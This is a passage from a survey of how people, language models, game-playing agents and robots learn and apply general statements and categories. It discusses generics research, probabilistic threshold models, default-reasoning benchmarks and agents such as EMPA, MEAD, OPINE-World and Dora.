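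*A Test Suite for Concepts* accepts much of this in a reply to a comment that dogs seem to sort objects more by size and texture, and people more by shape. The reply accepts that different senses, experiences and goals will give agents different concepts. It still expresses the hope that some concepts are so useful that nearly all agents will acquire them, and treats this as an empirical claim that researchers will eventually learn how to test. The iris experiment could not test it, since both runs used the same four measurements and neither involved a task that used the flowers. A better test would give agents different sensors and different jobs in the same building, and then check whether "floor" is among the categories they share.

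## General statements in people and language models

People learn much of what they know about categories from one another, and they rarely state it as a rate. A caretaker is more likely to say "floors are clean" than "80% of floors are clean". Linguists call "floors are clean" a generic statement, which is a general claim that has no quantifier such as "all" or "most" and can be true despite exceptions. Language models learn from text that contains many generic statements.

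"Floors are clean" allows exceptions, and few people would withdraw it because of one dirty kitchen floor. It is closer in meaning to "most floors are clean", but the truth of a generic statement doesn't depend simply on whether it holds for most members of the category. Leslie's *Generics Articulate Default Generalizations* points out that "ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false, although more ducks are female than lay eggs, since some females are immature or infertile. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" sounds true although only about 1% of ticks carry it, and "books are paperbacks" sounds false although more than 80% of books are.

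Leslie explains these judgements by the content of the property. People accept a generic statement even when few instances have the property if it is characteristic of the kind, such as how it reproduces, or striking, meaning something they would want a warning about. They may reject a generic statement about a common property if the exceptions have an equally concrete property of their own. For example, they may reject "books are paperbacks" because the other books are hardbacks, whereas ticks without Lyme disease just lack the disease.

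Being clean is neither characteristic of floors nor striking, so "floors are clean" should sound true only if most floors are clean. Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg (2009), in *Generics, prevalence, and default inferences*, put "attics are dusty" in the same group. Leslie also reports an experiment with invented animals in which people accepted generic statements about muddy feathers or broken legs only when a strong majority of the animals had them. It might then be enough for 80% of floors to be clean. But if dirt counts as a concrete property and not just a lack of cleanliness, dirty floors are like hardbacks, and "floors are clean" should sound false even at 80%. It is hard to tell from Leslie's account whether dirt counts as a concrete property.

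People might accept "attic floors give way" after a handful of accidents. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* describes failing to avoid something harmful as a worse mistake than avoiding something harmless. A cleaning robot might likewise do well to avoid attic floors even if only 1% of them give way, because a fall would do so much damage. However, a robot that stores only "attic floors give way" has merged the probability of a fall with the damage it would do, so it can't use the sentence to estimate how many attic floors need repair.

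Danger may also affect people's acceptance of generic statements less than earlier work assumed. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) ran three preregistered experiments with invented examples. Danger made people readier to accept a generic statement, but the effect was small. In a separate survey, people endorsed some of the standard textbook examples less than linguists had supposed.

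### From ducks in general to one duck

Khemlani and colleagues tested how people apply such beliefs to an individual they know nothing else about. Their 29 online volunteers learned, for example, that Quacky is a duck, and then rated the statement "Quacky lays eggs" from −3 (confident it is false) to 3 (confident it is true), with 0 meaning they couldn't tell. Another 17 volunteers estimated what share of each category has the property. The table gives averages over ten examples of each type.

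| Type of property | Example | Estimated share of the category | How often people attributed it to the individual | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic and common | Dogs have tails | 92% | 97% | 2.6 |
| Characteristic, one sex only | Lions have manes | 64% | 74% | 1.7 |
| Common but incidental | Cars have radios | 70% | 72% | 1.5 |
| Dangerous | Pit bulls maul children | 33% | 53% | 0.7 |
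| Common, but the generic sounds false | Canadians are right-handed | 60% | 36% | 0.6 |

If people had relied only on prevalence, they would have been more confident that a Canadian is right-handed than that a pit bull mauls children. But the mean ratings for these two types did not differ reliably, despite the large difference in estimated prevalence. The prevalence estimates were also inaccurate. They averaged 64% for properties that only one sex has, which can't belong to much more than half of a species.

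The 29 volunteers also said whether they agreed with the generic statements. When they accepted one about a dangerous property, they attributed the property to the individual 65% of the time, and when they rejected it, 15% of the time. Khemlani and colleagues conclude that accepting a generic statement disposes people to assume that any given member has the property, much as Reiter's floor rule does in logic. But people who accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" may also believe that more ticks carry it than people who reject the statement do, which could explain the difference. Other people gave the prevalence estimates, so the two percentages can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The comparison between dangerous properties and right-handedness is better evidence, though from a small sample.

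### Weak evidence, strong conclusions

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, proposed that people accept a generic statement on much weaker evidence than they assume when they hear one. In the original experiment, as described by Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, some participants read a generic statement about an invented animal, such as "lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. Others read that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of lorches have purple feathers and judged whether the generic statement was true.

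Participants who started from the generic statement estimated about 95% on average. For the others, the researchers averaged the percentages at which each person had answered "true", and the mean score was about 70%. This score isn't the minimum percentage people needed to accept the statement, since someone who answered "true" at 50, 70 and 90 would score 70. Even answering "true" at every level would give a score of 50, and some participants accepted a generic statement at 10%. The two tasks gave equal scores for sentences that contained "most", so the scoring method alone doesn't explain the gap.

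Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 112 American adults and added a 100% level. They found a gap of almost two standard deviations between the two groups. In a further study with 213 adults, half read about invented groups of people instead of animals, and the gap was about as large. The gap matters for stereotypes because a claim that a speaker accepts when it is true of only a minority of a group can lead listeners to expect it of nearly everyone in that group.

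Suppose that three out of ten workshop floors have a drain, and a caretaker considers that enough to say "workshop floors have drains". If a robot interprets the sentence as the participants did, it gives each of eight unseen workshop floors a 0.95 probability of having a drain. It then expects 7.6 drains, when the true average is 2.4, and may set off with a full tank of dirty water and nowhere to empty it. If it repeats the sentence to a second robot, that robot will also assume about 95%, because the sentence doesn't include the original count. If the caretaker had said "three out of ten", a robot with a flat prior would have given each floor a probability of 4/12, or 0.33.

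The robot may also be slow to discover the mistake. A floor without a drain disproves "all workshop floors have drains", but it's only an exception to "workshop floors have drains", and the generic statement doesn't specify how many exceptions would make it false.

The risk is probably smaller for "floors are clean", because cleanliness is temporary. People accept a generic statement about a temporary condition, such as muddy feathers, only if a strong majority of the category has it, and they infer less from such a statement. The large gap between how common a feature must be for people to accept the statement and how common they infer it to be appears with lasting features, such as the colour of an animal's fur. A floor's drain is more like these features than dirt is.

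*Generics in science communication* found that wording also affects how people read scientific conclusions. Participants took generic conclusions to apply more widely than ones in the past tense or ones with hedges such as "might", but they found the past-tense conclusions more credible than the generic ones. In a cleaning log, "the floors were clean on Monday" also records when the observation was made.

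### A threshold that the listener has to guess

Michael Tessler and Noah Goodman explain the gap with a probabilistic model, which Cella and colleagues summarise. A quantified sentence has a fixed threshold. For example, "most floors have drains" is true if more than half of them do. A generic statement also means that the prevalence is above some threshold $\theta$, but the listener doesn't know what $\theta$ is and has to rely on background knowledge. If $p$ is the share of instances that have the property, the listener's belief after hearing the statement is

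$$P(p\mid\text{generic})\propto P(p)\,P(\theta<p).$$

In a simple version, every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so $P(\theta<p)=p$ and each possible prevalence gets a weight proportional to its size. As an invented example, suppose the robot considers only three possible values for the share of workshop floors that have drains.

| Share of floors with drains | Probability before the statement | Probability after "workshop floors have drains" |
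|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The robot's expected share rises from 12% to 75%, mainly because the statement rules out the most likely possibility, that there are no drains.

In Tessler and Goodman's account, a speaker decides whether to make the statement by considering its effect on a listener. If the true share is 30%, the caretaker makes the statement because it raises the probability that the robot gives to 30% from 0.1 to 0.25. This produces the gap that Cimpian and colleagues found, since a share of 30% is enough for the speaker to make the statement, but the listener infers 75%. The statement also makes the robot's average estimate less accurate, moving it from 18 points too low to 45 points too high.

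The same calculation gives a different result for cleanliness, because hardly any building has no clean floors. Suppose the robot considers shares of 50%, 80% and 95% equally likely. After hearing "floors are clean", it gives them probabilities of 0.22, 0.36 and 0.42. A caretaker who knows that half of the floors are clean would not say this, since saying it would lower the robot's probability for the true share from 0.33 to 0.22. If 80% are clean, he would barely be willing to say it. The statement raises the robot's expected share only from 75% to 80%, which fits the finding that general statements about temporary conditions need a strong majority.

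Cella and colleagues tested a prediction of this account. If background expectations determine what listeners infer, they should infer less from a generic statement about a category whose members they expect to vary. Cella and colleagues measured these expectations with a task that Nisbett and colleagues developed in 1983. Participants learned that three members of a category had a property and judged how widely it would apply to the rest. They generalised further for invented animals than for invented groups of people, but generic statements led to similar estimates for both. The account therefore needs revision by the standard that Cella and colleagues set beforehand.

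The objection is serious but not decisive, because the model uses the whole distribution of possible prevalences, and a judgement based on three examples doesn't reveal that distribution. If a listener considers only two possibilities, that no members of a group have a property or that nearly all do, any generic statement will produce a high estimate, whatever probabilities the listener gave the two beforehand. The difference between animals and people might also have been too small to detect among estimates that were already high.

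Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz instead propose that people confuse how representative a property is of a category with how common it is. They predict higher estimates of how common dangerous properties are, because danger makes a property seem more representative, while Tessler and Goodman predict lower estimates because such properties are usually rare. The earlier studies that Cella and colleagues review mostly support the prediction of lower estimates. However, some used familiar animals such as ticks, and participants may have already known that few ticks carry disease.

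Another proposal replaces the unknown threshold with a comparison between categories. According to *Generics and Alternatives*, how acceptable it is to say "$G$s are $f$" depends on the difference

$$P(f\mid G)-P(f\mid\text{alternatives to }G).$$

If 80% of floors are clean but 90% of tables and shelves are, the difference is −0.1, and "floors are clean" is a poor generalization even though most floors are clean. For "ticks carry Lyme disease", the difference is at most 0.01, so prevalence and contrast alone can't explain why the sentence sounds natural. The formula also needs to account for danger.

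### When people treat "all" as a generic

Category-based induction is reasoning from what is true of one category to what is true of its members or of another category. If an agent learns that all animals have a certain chemical in their nerves, it should be equally sure that mammals have it and that reptiles have it. Leslie describes experiments by Steven Sloman in which people judged the conclusion about mammals to follow more strongly, although they agreed that reptiles are animals. In a study by Martin Jönsson and James Hampton, people thought that "all ravens are black" was more likely to be true than "all young jungle ravens are black". The first statement cannot be more likely than the second, because young jungle ravens are ravens.

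Leslie proposes that generic statements express people's most basic way of generalising, and that people sometimes fall back on it when they read "all". A person can reasonably think that ravens are black but be less sure about young jungle ravens, which may be exceptions. No known language has a special word for the generic, comparable to "all" or "some" in English. Leslie suggests this is because speakers need a word only to signal something other than the default.

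Leslie and Susan Gelman showed four-year-olds eight invented creatures called gorps, six of which had curly hair. The children said "yes" to "do gorps have curly hair?" on 83% of trials and to "do all of these gorps have curly hair?" on 21%. But they said "yes" to "do all gorps have curly hair?" on 51% of trials, even though the two exceptions were still in front of them. Adults make a similar mistake less often. People who had just rejected "male ducks lay eggs" then accepted "all ducks lay eggs" on almost 20% of trials.

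The gorp and duck experiments are good evidence for Leslie's view, because the participants had the counterexamples in front of them or had just acknowledged them. The nerve chemical experiment is weaker evidence. People rarely treat a sentence that begins with "all" as certain, and someone who thinks the speaker may have exaggerated has a good reason to be less sure about reptiles, which are less typical animals. Similarly, someone told that all the floors in a building are level may be more confident about the offices than about the boiler room. The participants may also just have judged each group by how similar it is to a typical animal.

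### Language models that propose rules

Tests of language models usually use invented categories, so that a model can't answer by repeating facts from its training data. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) generate trees of such categories. Each category can have subcategories, named members and properties that apply to everything below it. They hide some of these facts from the model and give it observations that the hidden facts would explain. The model has to propose the missing facts.

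In the simplest case, the model reads that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are dalpists and that all three are rainy. The expected answer is that dalpists are rainy. In a taller tree of categories, Amy might be a rompus and Pamela a sarper, and both rompuses and sarpers are dalpists. Other questions leave out the fact that an individual belongs to a category, or that one category is part of another.

Sun and Saparov give each answer three scores. Weak accuracy requires only that the proposed rules explain all the observations, while strong accuracy requires that they exactly match the hidden facts, which are the simplest explanation. The quality score is the average number of times each proposed rule helps explain an observation, divided by the same average for the hidden facts. In their example, five proposed rules are used ten times in total and three hidden facts are used nine times, so the score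 is (10/5)/(9/3) ≈ 0.67.

They tested seven models (GPT-5.4, o3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1) on 100 questions in each condition. With one hidden fact and a tree of height 1, every model in the basic comparison was right more than 80% of the time by both measures. Accuracy generally fell as the trees grew taller. At height 4, Gemma's weak accuracy was near 50% when it had to work out which category an individual belonged to, but only about 10% when it had to find a missing link between categories.

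Accuracy fell faster when several facts were missing. Between heights 1 and 2, it dropped from above 80% to below 50% for all the models in this comparison except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At height 4, the models still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but they almost never found the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 and o3 did consistently better than Llama 3 70B. On the shorter trees, their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower.

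The most common error was to add unnecessary rules. For example, if dropants are a kind of gomper, a model might propose both that every gomper is rainy and that every dropant is rainy. Training on similar questions helped a small model, Qwen3-4B, but mostly with easy cases. Its strong accuracy rose by 11 percentage points at height 1 and by 1.5 at height 4.

The scoring rewards generalising beyond the observed cases. In one of the examples with a height of 2, gergits are a kind of dalpist, and the prompt describes no individual gergit. The expected answer is that all dalpists are rainy, which includes gergits. Similarly, a robot that had seen clean floors in offices and corridors would get full marks for concluding that workshop floors are clean too. If it proposed separate rules for offices and corridors, it would explain everything it had seen but lose marks for quality. The hidden rules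 also have no exceptions, whereas after three rainy dalpists, a probability model with a flat prior gives the next one only a 4/5 chance of being rainy. Low strong accuracy can therefore reflect caution as well as poor reasoning, although unnecessary rules, such as the one about dropants, are mistakes.

### Language models and exceptions

*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) is an early test of whether models can handle exceptions. It gave seven models generic statements such as "birds fly", along with an exception ("penguins don't fly"), a supporting example ("owls fly") or something irrelevant ("lions have manes"). Given an exception, the models changed their answers in ways that resembled human reasoning.

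Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) ran a larger test in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, with 28 models and 20 patterns of inference from the literature on default logic. In one pattern, birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies. In another, penguins are birds that don't fly and Tweety is a penguin, so Tweety doesn't fly. A third tests whether a model still applies a general statement to other individuals after learning of one exception. If heavy blocks are on the table, blocks A and B are heavy, and A is not on the table, the model should still infer that B is on the table. For the robot, this would mean still expecting a clean study floor after finding a dirty kitchen.

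On the 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken consider uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the expected answer about 96% of the time and GPT-4 93.5%. Seven models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and three scored well below it. All 28 models date from about 2023 and 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to newer models.

Asking the models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy. Among those that had scored above 75%, it fell by an average of 11 percentage points. In their written reasoning, some models treated an exception as a refutation of the general statement, or required strict proof when the question called for a reasonable guess. The effect varied a good deal, and one version of GPT-4o improved by 17 points.

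A high score also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. One of the "uncontroversial" patterns is to infer that something isn't in a category because it lacks a property the category generally has. For example, adults have driving licences and Mary doesn't have one, so Mary is not an adult. By the same reasoning, a dirty surface isn't a floor, because floors are clean. But if 20% of floors are dirty and only 5% of tables are, dirt is evidence that a surface is a floor rather than a table. A model that refused to conclude that it isn't a floor would be marked wrong for a sensible answer.

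Kirkpatrick and Sterken also tested whether models distinguish "cats are cute" from "all cats are cute". The table gives the average results for the simplest pattern.

| Premises | Question about Chuck | Expected answer | Models that gave it, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute, and Chuck is a cat | Is it reasonable to infer that he is cute? | Yes | 80.5% |
| Cats are cute, and Chuck is a cat | Does it follow deductively that he is cute? | No | 25.1% |
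| All cats are cute, and Chuck is a cat | Does it follow deductively that he is cute? | Yes | 74.8% |

The models wrongly answered "yes" to the second question about 75% of the time, almost exactly as often as they correctly answered "yes" to the third, so adding "all" made almost no difference on average. They may have read "cats are cute" as a claim about every cat, or failed to understand "deductively". Or, as Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest, some may have tended to answer "yes" whatever the question was.

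In some of the other patterns, the low scores with "all" are harder to interpret. The premises that all heavy blocks are on the table, that block A is heavy, and that A is not on the table contradict each other. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the expected answer about block B is "yes", but only about 30% of answers agreed. A model might reasonably answer "no" because the premises make no sense, without having confused a generic statement with a universal one.

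### What the answers reveal about representation

In Kirkpatrick and Sterken's test, the pattern of the models' answers about real categories closely matched the pattern for nonsense ones, with a correlation of 0.95. The models could not have looked up a stored fact about an invented category such as zarpies, so they must have been responding to something in the form of the argument.

It is much less clear how language models reach these answers. A model could infer that a new dalpist is rainy from a rule about dalpists, from an estimated rate, or from the new dalpist's similarity to Amy and Pamela. It could also complete a familiar pattern of words without representing dalpists as a category in any lasting way. All of these can produce the same answer. The experiments on people with ducks and gorps have the same problem, because they also infer a mental process from answers to questions.

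Behaviour can still be evidence against a particular proposal. If a model consulted one default rule however a question was phrased, the order of the premises should not matter. But some models did much better when the fact about the individual came before the general statement, while others did worse. Rewording a question about the blocks sometimes left the pattern of answers almost unchanged and sometimes changed it completely. These results are hard to reconcile with a single rule that works the same way every time, although a model might have such a rule and fail to apply it under some wordings.

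For a more direct test, researchers could look for the internal activity that represents "dalpists are rainy", change it to represent "dalpists are dry", and then ask the model about Amy, Pamela and a dalpist it had not encountered before. If all three answers changed, that would be evidence of a shared record for the category. If only the answers about Amy and Pamela changed, the model would probably be relying on the individual examples.

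## Game agents that learn types of object

The world model of some game-playing agents is a program that a person can read to see whether the agent keeps a shared record for a category. If the program contains one rule for all the spikes in a game, the agent has a record for the category "spike". Language models are harder to examine because a researcher has to search their internal activity for such a record.

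A type-level rule describes what happens when the player touches any object of a given type, for example

$$\mathrm{Spike}(x)\wedge\mathrm{Touches}(\mathrm{player},x)\rightarrow\mathrm{GameOver}.$$

An agent that learns rules for types of object can lose by touching one spike and then avoid every other spike, including those on levels it hasn't reached. If it stored each object separately, it would learn only about the spike it touched. In a game with 50 objects of 5 types, the agent needs 5 contacts instead of 50 to learn what the player's touch does. The reduction is larger for collisions between objects, where there are 15 pairs of types (counting each type paired with itself) and 1,225 pairs of objects.

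### One collision per pair of types

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an early agent of this kind. EMPA receives a list of objects with their types and locations, and learns what happens when an object of one type hits an object of another. It assumes that all objects of a type behave alike and that the same collision always has the same result, so it can learn a lot about the rule from one collision. It therefore plans some routes solely to cause collisions between types it has not yet seen touch. After the player picks up an item such as a key, EMPA tests the player's collisions again, because a locked door may now open.

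Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its shape. They measured learning efficiency by combining the share of levels won with the number of levels won per action. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a neural network that learns from pixels by trial and error, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a handful of times, whereas DDQN typically did so hundreds or thousands of times. Tsividis and colleagues stress that DDQN starts without the background knowledge they built into EMPA, so the gap between EMPA and DDQN mostly measures how much that knowledge helps.

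EMPA lacks some of the knowledge people have about games. After finding one way to win, EMPA may keep searching for others, while people expect a game to have only one. This expectation is an overhypothesis, like the belief that the marbles in each bag are all the same colour.

EMPA also cannot correct its categories. When an object breaks a rule, EMPA treats the outcome as dependent on the player's state, such as whether the player has a key. It never splits the type into two kinds of object. Tsividis and colleagues leave the discovery of subtypes to future work.

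### Objects of a type the agent has never met

A rule about spikes does not help an agent when it first meets a potion. *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2025) tested whether an agent can carry knowledge over to new types of object. Its agent, MEAD, describes the world as a list of items, each with an identity and an attribute, such as "potion, in the inventory". MEAD acts by proposing a new attribute for one item, and a short routine then carries out the steps, such as walking to the potion. A neural network predicts the probability that the proposed change will succeed. While exploring, MEAD plans towards combinations of situation and action it has rarely tried.

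GX-Chen and colleagues trained MEAD for 200,000 frames on a dungeon game containing horns and wands that freeze things, then moved it to games with items it had never encountered, boots or potions that make the player levitate. It did reasonably well before any training on the new games, and improved with up to 50,000 further frames. Dreamer-v3 and PPO, two standard learning agents that used the same items and attributes, learned the new games more slowly after exploring the first game than when they started untrained. Dreamer-v3 did benefit from earlier training that rewarded it for using the items.

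GX-Chen and colleagues examined MEAD's network and found that it grouped unfamiliar objects by attribute. The network had apparently learned that the player can pick up any item it is standing on, a general rule that can also apply to new types of item.

The test made the transfer easier in two ways. The routine for using an item decides whether to wear it, drink it or zap it, so MEAD had to learn little more than "stand on it, pick it up, use it". The network also received each item's identity as a vector built from the words in its description, and similar wording may have helped it treat new objects like old ones. In a harder game that required both a freezing item and a levitating one, earlier training on freezing items no longer gave good results from the start, and a MEAD agent that started untrained eventually earned higher rewards than the one with earlier training. MEAD also needs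 someone to supply the items and attributes. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a network to extract them from the game's raw output, but the training labels came from their own hand-written method.

### OPINE-World: from pixels to typed objects

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that has to find the types of object itself. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The benchmark scores an agent by comparing the number of actions it needs to complete each level with the number that people need. In September 2026, the language model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard test software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with a proprietary adapter, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

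OPINE-World uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to play games and write a world model in Python. One part of this program turns each screen into a list of objects, each with an identity, a guessed type and properties such as position, colour and rotation. The program matches objects between successive screens to distinguish a block that moved from one that vanished while another appeared. It can also store relevant history if the current screen doesn't contain enough information to predict the next one.

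Another part, the transition program, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Its rules contain variables in place of particular objects. A simplified rule for movement is

$$x'(p)=\begin{cases}x(p)+1 & \text{if } p \text{ moves right and no wall blocks it}\\ x(p) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p$ can be any object of the type "player", $x(p)$ is its column and $x'(p)$ is its column after the move. The same rule then works on a later level with a different layout.

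The agent records everything it observes, and the program must reproduce the whole record. During play, the agent compares each new screen with the program's prediction. If they differ, the agent abandons its current plan, may collect a few more observations, and has the language model rewrite the program until it fits the whole record again.

A program could pass this check by storing the record and looking up each answer, but it would be useless on a new level. OPINE-World therefore rejects programs that read the file containing the record. A separate language-model critic also checks periodically for numbers that apply to only one layout and for unsupported generalisations. Still, Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that a program that fits every past observation may be wrong about objects the agent has never touched.

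The agent also keeps notes in ordinary language for ideas too uncertain to put into the program. A note might record that an object's colour could matter, or why the agent rejected an earlier explanation.

### How errors in the categories direct exploration

The program gives one definite prediction even if the agent has tried something only once. OPINE-World therefore also counts what happened each time. It groups its observations by the type of object, the action and the surroundings. If group $j$ contains $n_j$ observations, $C(j,e)$ of them had effect $e$, and there are $m$ possible effects, the estimated probability of $e$ is

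$$\hat q_j(e)=\frac{1+C(j,e)}{m+n_j}.$$

This is Laplace's rule extended to more than two outcomes. The agent's uncertainty about the group is the entropy of these probabilities divided by its largest possible value,

$$\eta_j=\frac{H(\hat q_j)}{\log m},$$

which is 1 for a group it has never observed and approaches 0 as the same effect keeps recurring.

In the paper's example, a player tries to move right ten times and succeeds six times. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. If the results are mixed, the agent has probably overlooked something that affects the outcome. Here it has overlooked whether a wall is in the way. The table shows the uncertainty when only two effects are possible.

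| Group | Moved | Stayed put | Uncertainty $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts to move right | 6 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Nothing to the right | 6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Wall to the right | 0 | 4 | 0.65 |

Dividing the attempts by whether there is a wall reduces the average uncertainty from 0.98 to 0.59. The remaining uncertainty is due to the small number of observations.

Mixed results can also mean that a type is too broad. If the agent has put movable blocks and fixed walls in one type, only some members will move when pushed. Courtis and colleagues call the average uncertainty over all groups "ontology error", but a high value doesn't by itself show that a type is too broad, because the error also rises when evidence is sparse or when the program has confused one object with another. OPINE-World focuses mainly on groups that are both large and mixed, tests properties that might separate the results,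 and passes the useful ones to the language model when it next rewrites the program.

The counts also guide what the agent tries next. It receives a ranking of type and action combinations that favours those it has seldom tried or that have given mixed results. If a property such as "blocked by a wall" explains the mixed results, the agent can treat that combination as understood and explore others. It also receives a list of property values it has seen but never tested, such as a door in a colour it hasn't touched.

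If the cleaning robot used this method, it would treat three clean floors and one dirty one as a sign that "floor" is too coarse a category. It would look for a property that set the dirty kitchen apart, whereas the model with a shared rate allows for the mixture and predicts 0.8 for the next floor. This search makes sense if the robot can observe what makes floors dirty. If the cause is hidden, such as who spilled a drink last night, the robot may find no useful property or settle on one that fits by coincidence.

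### Results with and without the uncertainty counts

Courtis and colleagues report that OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, while Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 1.5%. OPINE-World completed 20 of the games. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% comes from a different, semi-private set, so it is not comparable with OPINE-World's score. Developers can also study the public games in advance. Courtis and colleagues mention an NVIDIA system that used a stronger language model and had reported 85.1% by July 2026. OPINE-World could use up to two billion tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) on a single game.

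Without the uncertainty counts, the score fell to 58.2% and the number of completed games to 12. The scoring explains part of this drop. Later levels carry more weight, and an agent must complete the earlier ones to reach them. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6, so an agent that is stuck on level 3 can score at most (1 + 2)/21, or 14%. Failing to discover one rule can therefore lose an agent most of the points. The score for a level also depends on the square of the ratio of human to agent actions, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the marks. Exploring takes extra actions, which lower the score on a level, but it may be the only way to reach the next one.

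The records of play fit this explanation. In one game, the agent without the counts kept rearranging pieces it already understood, even after it had reached the exact arrangement it was aiming for and received no reward. In another, it failed to carry over what it had already learned about a type of object. But the counts didn't always help. In seven of the 25 games, the two versions didn't differ meaningfully in what they tested, and in one game the full system investigated something unrelated to the goal.

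Random exploration was a poor substitute for the counts. With a limit of 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66.0% and the version without the counts scored 53.0%. When the version without the counts was also given a 10% chance of replacing each new plan with a move towards a random object, it scored 39.5%.

The counts affect both how the language model writes the program and where the agent explores. To separate the two effects, Courtis and colleagues gave several versions the same 757 actions from one game and tested the resulting programs on 100,000 unseen transitions.

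| Version | Correct predictions, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| Full system | 83.9% |
| Everything in one large function | 73.2% |
| Without the uncertainty counts | 71.6% |
| Without notes in ordinary language | 66.9% |
| Separate rules for each type | 64.4% |

Standard deviations between runs ranged from 9 to 24 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the low score for separate rules suggests a weakness in type-level rules. When a block hits a door, the result may depend on both, and a program that must assign each effect to one type has no natural way to represent this. EMPA avoids the problem by attaching its rules to pairs of types. OPINE-World keeps a list of typed objects but lets one function calculate effects that involve several of them.

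### Two tiles that look alike

Suppose OPINE-World is playing a game with grey tiles and has walked onto three of them safely. Its program now has the rule that the player can walk on grey tiles. With two possible outcomes, the counts give the next grey tile a (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 probability of being safe. But the agent plans its route with the program, which doesn't include the 0.2 probability that the tile is unsafe, so it walks onto a fourth grey tile and the game ends.

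The program had predicted that the player would be standing on the tile with the game still running. The record now contradicts that prediction, so the agent has to change the rule. The uncertainty for grey tiles rises from 0.72 to 0.92.

Suppose that on the fourth step, unlike the first three, the tile was next to a wall and the player was carrying a key. Dividing the four steps by either property separates the three safe ones from the fatal one and reduces the average uncertainty by 0.15. OPINE-World's basic test for a new property requires a reduction of at least 0.05 and one group with at least three observations, of which at least 95% had the same effect. Both properties pass, so the agent needs an experiment to choose between them. EMPA would consider only the key, because it never splits a type.

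| Experiment | If tiles next to walls are deadly | If carrying the key makes grey tiles deadly |
|---|---|---|
| Step on a tile away from the walls, with the key | safe | game ends |
| Step on a tile next to a wall, without the key | game ends | safe |

If exactly one of the explanations is right, the agent can identify it with either experiment, but one is riskier. If the agent thinks the wall is the cause with probability 0.7, stepping on a tile away from the walls with the key has a 0.3 chance of ending the game, while stepping on a tile next to a wall without the key has a 0.7 chance. So it should try the tile away from the walls.

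If the player survives, the agent can split "grey tile" into two types, tiles next to walls and all others. It keeps the old rule for the others and predicts that any grey tile next to a wall will end the game, including those on levels it has not reached. If the deadly tile differed from the others only in position, the agent could still store it as a single exception, but it could not use that exception to predict what other tiles do. OPINE-World leaves position out of its standard list of candidate properties because position could separate any two objects, even two of the same type.

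With this remedy, the agent must die at least once to discover the error, and may have to die more times to find the cause. In a game, it can restart the level and keep everything it has learned, so dying only means taking some extra actions. A robot that falls through an attic floor may not get a second attempt.

The agent must also be able to repeat the mistake. In a deterministic game, it can return to the same situation and change one thing at a time, so any difference in the result must come from that change. If the robot finds a floor clean on Monday and dirty on Tuesday, it may have overlooked a property of the floor, or somebody may have walked in with muddy shoes. The game also ends as soon as the player steps on the deadly tile, so the agent cannot miss its mistake, whereas a robot can miss one if it never checks a floor it assumes is clean.

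## Dora: a robot that searches offices it has never seen

A robot in an unfamiliar building can't restart after a mistake, as a game agent can, and it must plan around rooms and objects it has not found yet. *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds* (Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues, 2017) describes Dora, a robot built to work under these conditions. In the main example, Dora has to find a copy of *AI Magazine* in an office building. It starts without a map, knows of only one room and has not yet found any magazines.

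Dora's knowledge has three layers. The instance layer is a map of the current building, with the places, rooms and objects Dora has found and probabilities for anything uncertain. The default layer holds general knowledge about categories, for example that a meeting room contains a magazine with probability 0.8. The diagnostic layer describes how actions can fail and lets Dora propose new defaults. Dora uses this layer only after a failure, because planning for every possible failure would take too long.

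A cleaning robot built this way would store "the kitchen floor is dirty" in its instance layer and "a floor is clean with probability 0.8" in its default layer. Its diagnostic layer might include the possibility that a rug hides some of the dirt.

The defaults also help Dora work out what kind of room it is in. If it sees a fridge and a microwave, it can infer that the room is probably a kitchen. In the magazine example, it combines the shape and appearance of its first room with its default knowledge, and calculates a probability of 0.52 that the room is an office, 0.24 that it is a corridor and 0.24 that it is a meeting room. It then uses default knowledge about which types of room adjoin each other to calculate probabilities for what lies beyond the room.

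### Imagined rooms and objects

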